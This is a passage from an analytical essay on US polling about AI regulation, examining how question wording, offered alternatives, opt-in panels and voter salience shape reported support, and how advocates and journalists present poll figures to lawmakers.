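In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 20% of respondents would let states set their own rules, another 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 16% would forbid it. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 59% of voters opposed an earlier proposal for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. GBH (2026), a public broadcaster, reported that most Massachusetts voters wanted their state to lead on AI safety standards instead of waiting for others.

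These answers don't contradict each other, because one person could prefer a national law, want their state to act until there is one, and object to a ban on state laws with nothing in its place. Supporters of the Obernolte–Trahan bill could accurately quote Annenberg's 52%, and opponents the institute's 70%. Annenberg has the better sample, but it asked who should lead, not whether states should be free to act in the meantime, and a third of its respondents weren't sure.

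### What the questions leave out

Support for a proposal in a poll depends on the alternative offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked about three pairs of options. When the choice was between banning more powerful AI systems until research proved them safe and having no regulation of AI at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to the ban was a set of mandatory safety measures, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safety measures. Respondents also preferred safety measures to no regulation, by 78% to 8%. These answers are consistent, with safety measures ranked first, the ban second and no regulation last, but quoting only the 63% would give the impression that most voters want a ban.

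Support in the same poll ranged from 55% to 86%. The high figures came from agree/disagree statements. For example, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should address it. This format tends to inflate agreement, and the statements came with no opposing argument. Support was lower when the institute described a specific policy and gave the case for and against it, at 59% for government testing and 55% for working with other countries on shared standards.

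Most of the questions also leave out the downsides of regulation. Quinnipiac did include a trade-off, and the 86% in its poll supported safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a poll by Inquire, a Republican polling firm, in which 67% in each state wanted reasonable safety measures even if the United States isn't always first in the AI race. Neither trade-off involves a direct sacrifice by the respondent, and people who dislike the pace of AI may see slowing it down as a benefit.

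To see how people respond when they know more, the Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 people a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal for *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). Experts from both sides had reviewed the material. After reading it, 79% favoured a government test for AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether to lend them money. In the 2026 survey, apparently without the briefings, 78% favoured the same proposal. Reading the opponents' case therefore seems to have changed little, at least on this question and among people from the same opt-in panels. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab went further in October 2025 by having 202 people from across the country discuss proposals from Colorado's AI law. Researchers compared their views with those of 273 people who had not taken part, according to the lab's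 *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. Deliberation is a slow way to measure opinion, but it gets closer to what people would think if they had studied a law.

People can want more regulation without trusting anyone to do it. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in August 2024. In both surveys, 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly. When Navigator asked voters to pick the three bodies they most trusted to regulate AI, 48% chose independent experts and 33% chose a new federal agency. Yet 80% of Maryland's respondents favoured creating one. A person can want an agency because nobody else is regulating AI, yet doubt that it would do the job well.

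### How much voters care

Navigator asked voters to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In October 2026, 21% chose AI, up from 7% in December 2025. That put AI level with crime and taxes but well below inflation and the cost of living, at 61%. AI ranked last of 13 issues in a survey of 1,502 registered voters reported in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026). The survey was conducted for a group launched in September by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had campaigned against. The group had reason to prefer a higher ranking, which makes the result more believable.

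The AI Policy Institute acknowledged in a 2024 description of its mission that AI was less politically salient than other topics. A finding that 66% of voters support regulation can still be accurate when only 21% rank AI among their top five issues. But because AI is a low priority, lawmakers who ignore the majority may not lose votes over it at the next election.

Pollsters sometimes ask whether a candidate's position on AI would make someone more or less likely to vote for them. More than seven in ten voters in Iowa and Ohio said they would be more likely to back a Senate candidate who supported AI safety measures. Such answers exaggerate the effect because a loyal Republican or Democrat can say "more likely" to signal approval and then vote as they always do. The AI Policy Institute's 2024 California poll included the option that a representative's support for the bill "wouldn't make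 a difference", and 47% chose it. Another 38% said they would be more likely to vote for a supporter, and 16% more likely to vote against one.

### How the figures reach lawmakers

Few lawmakers seem to have publicly cited a poll as their reason for a vote on AI. Most documented uses are by poll sponsors trying to persuade lawmakers. The AI Policy Institute says it plans to use polling to build relationships with lawmakers and press them to act. In its *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic’s Proposed Changes*, the institute's director told policymakers that they "must take note of this undeniable public mandate" for the bill in its strictest form. The poll asked 1,000 people online about legal details, such as the powers of a proposed government division, that few of them can have thought about before.

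The Chamber got its poll into Politico's California newsletter shortly before the final votes, but did not at first publish the full results. The Assembly passed the bill anyway, 41 to 9 in its initial vote. Newsom then vetoed it, although Fortune (2024) reported a YouGov finding that nearly 80% of voters supported it. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic functions of large systems. CalChamber (2024) thanked him for the veto.

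In 2026, poll sponsors targeted individual members of Congress. Tech Oversight Project's *Obernolte and Trahan's Constituents Oppose Their Efforts to Weaken AI Laws* (2026) reports polls from the two representatives' districts. In Obernolte's district, 56% opposed weakening California's laws on catastrophic risk, and 43% said they would be less likely to support a candidate who backed weakening them. "Weakening" is the advocacy group's description. The bill's supporters could call the same change a single national standard, and a poll with that wording might well have produced a different majority. In a memo on Iowa and Ohio published days before the midterms, Inquire told candidates that opposing "common-sense safety measures" risked a political backlash. The memo does not disclose who paid for the poll.

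Journalists add their own interpretation to poll results. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* took the Maryland survey to suggest that lawmakers would face increasing pressure to support new rules, though the survey's AI questions measured support for policies, not how much voters cared about them. The Miami Herald's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reported that 68% would support a formal government review of advanced AI models, but the AI Policy Institute had asked people to choose between that and relying mostly on companies' own tests. When it simply asked whether people supported or opposed a formal review, 65% supported it. The difference is small, but the same change of format could have mattered a great deal in the institute's questions about a ban.

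### Many polls, one result

Advocates of regulation have a good response to criticism of any single poll, because different polls keep finding the same result. Republican and progressive pollsters, universities and campaign groups all find majority support for AI rules, and both random and opt-in samples show it. If biased wording were producing this result, some pollster with a different bias should have found the opposite.

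Critics reply that polls buying respondents from the same suppliers are likely to share an error, which neither averaging the polls nor enlarging the sample removes. The Maryland programme surveyed almost 20,000 people in its first round of state and district polls, but recruited them through the same group of panels, including Cint and Dynata, which also supply other pollsters. Agreement between its 39 areas is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between 39 independent polls. The programme also chose its policy questions because earlier surveys had found majorities in both parties for those policies. The survey could show whether that agreement extends to competitive districts, but the proportion of policies with bipartisan support is weak evidence of how often the parties agree in general.

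Quinnipiac, Annenberg and USC use random samples rather than buying respondents from opt-in panels, and they found majorities at least as large as Navigator's. This answers the criticism about recruitment but not the one about wording, because pollsters can ask one-sided questions by telephone as easily as online. Nearly all the 2026 questions frame regulation as a matter of safety or of whether the government is doing enough, and few people oppose safety. The Chamber's poll, the only one here that found more opposition than support, did so by describing fines, bureaucrats and lost jobs.

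However, that poll concerned a single named bill, and its description of the bill was misleading. Support for regulation in general has held up better against opposing arguments, as in the AI Policy Institute's questions and the Maryland briefings, though those respondents all came from opt-in panels. Apart from Quinnipiac's mention of slower development, none of the random-sample questions in the 2026 table mentioned a drawback of regulation or an opposing argument, so it isn't known how much support would remain if they did.
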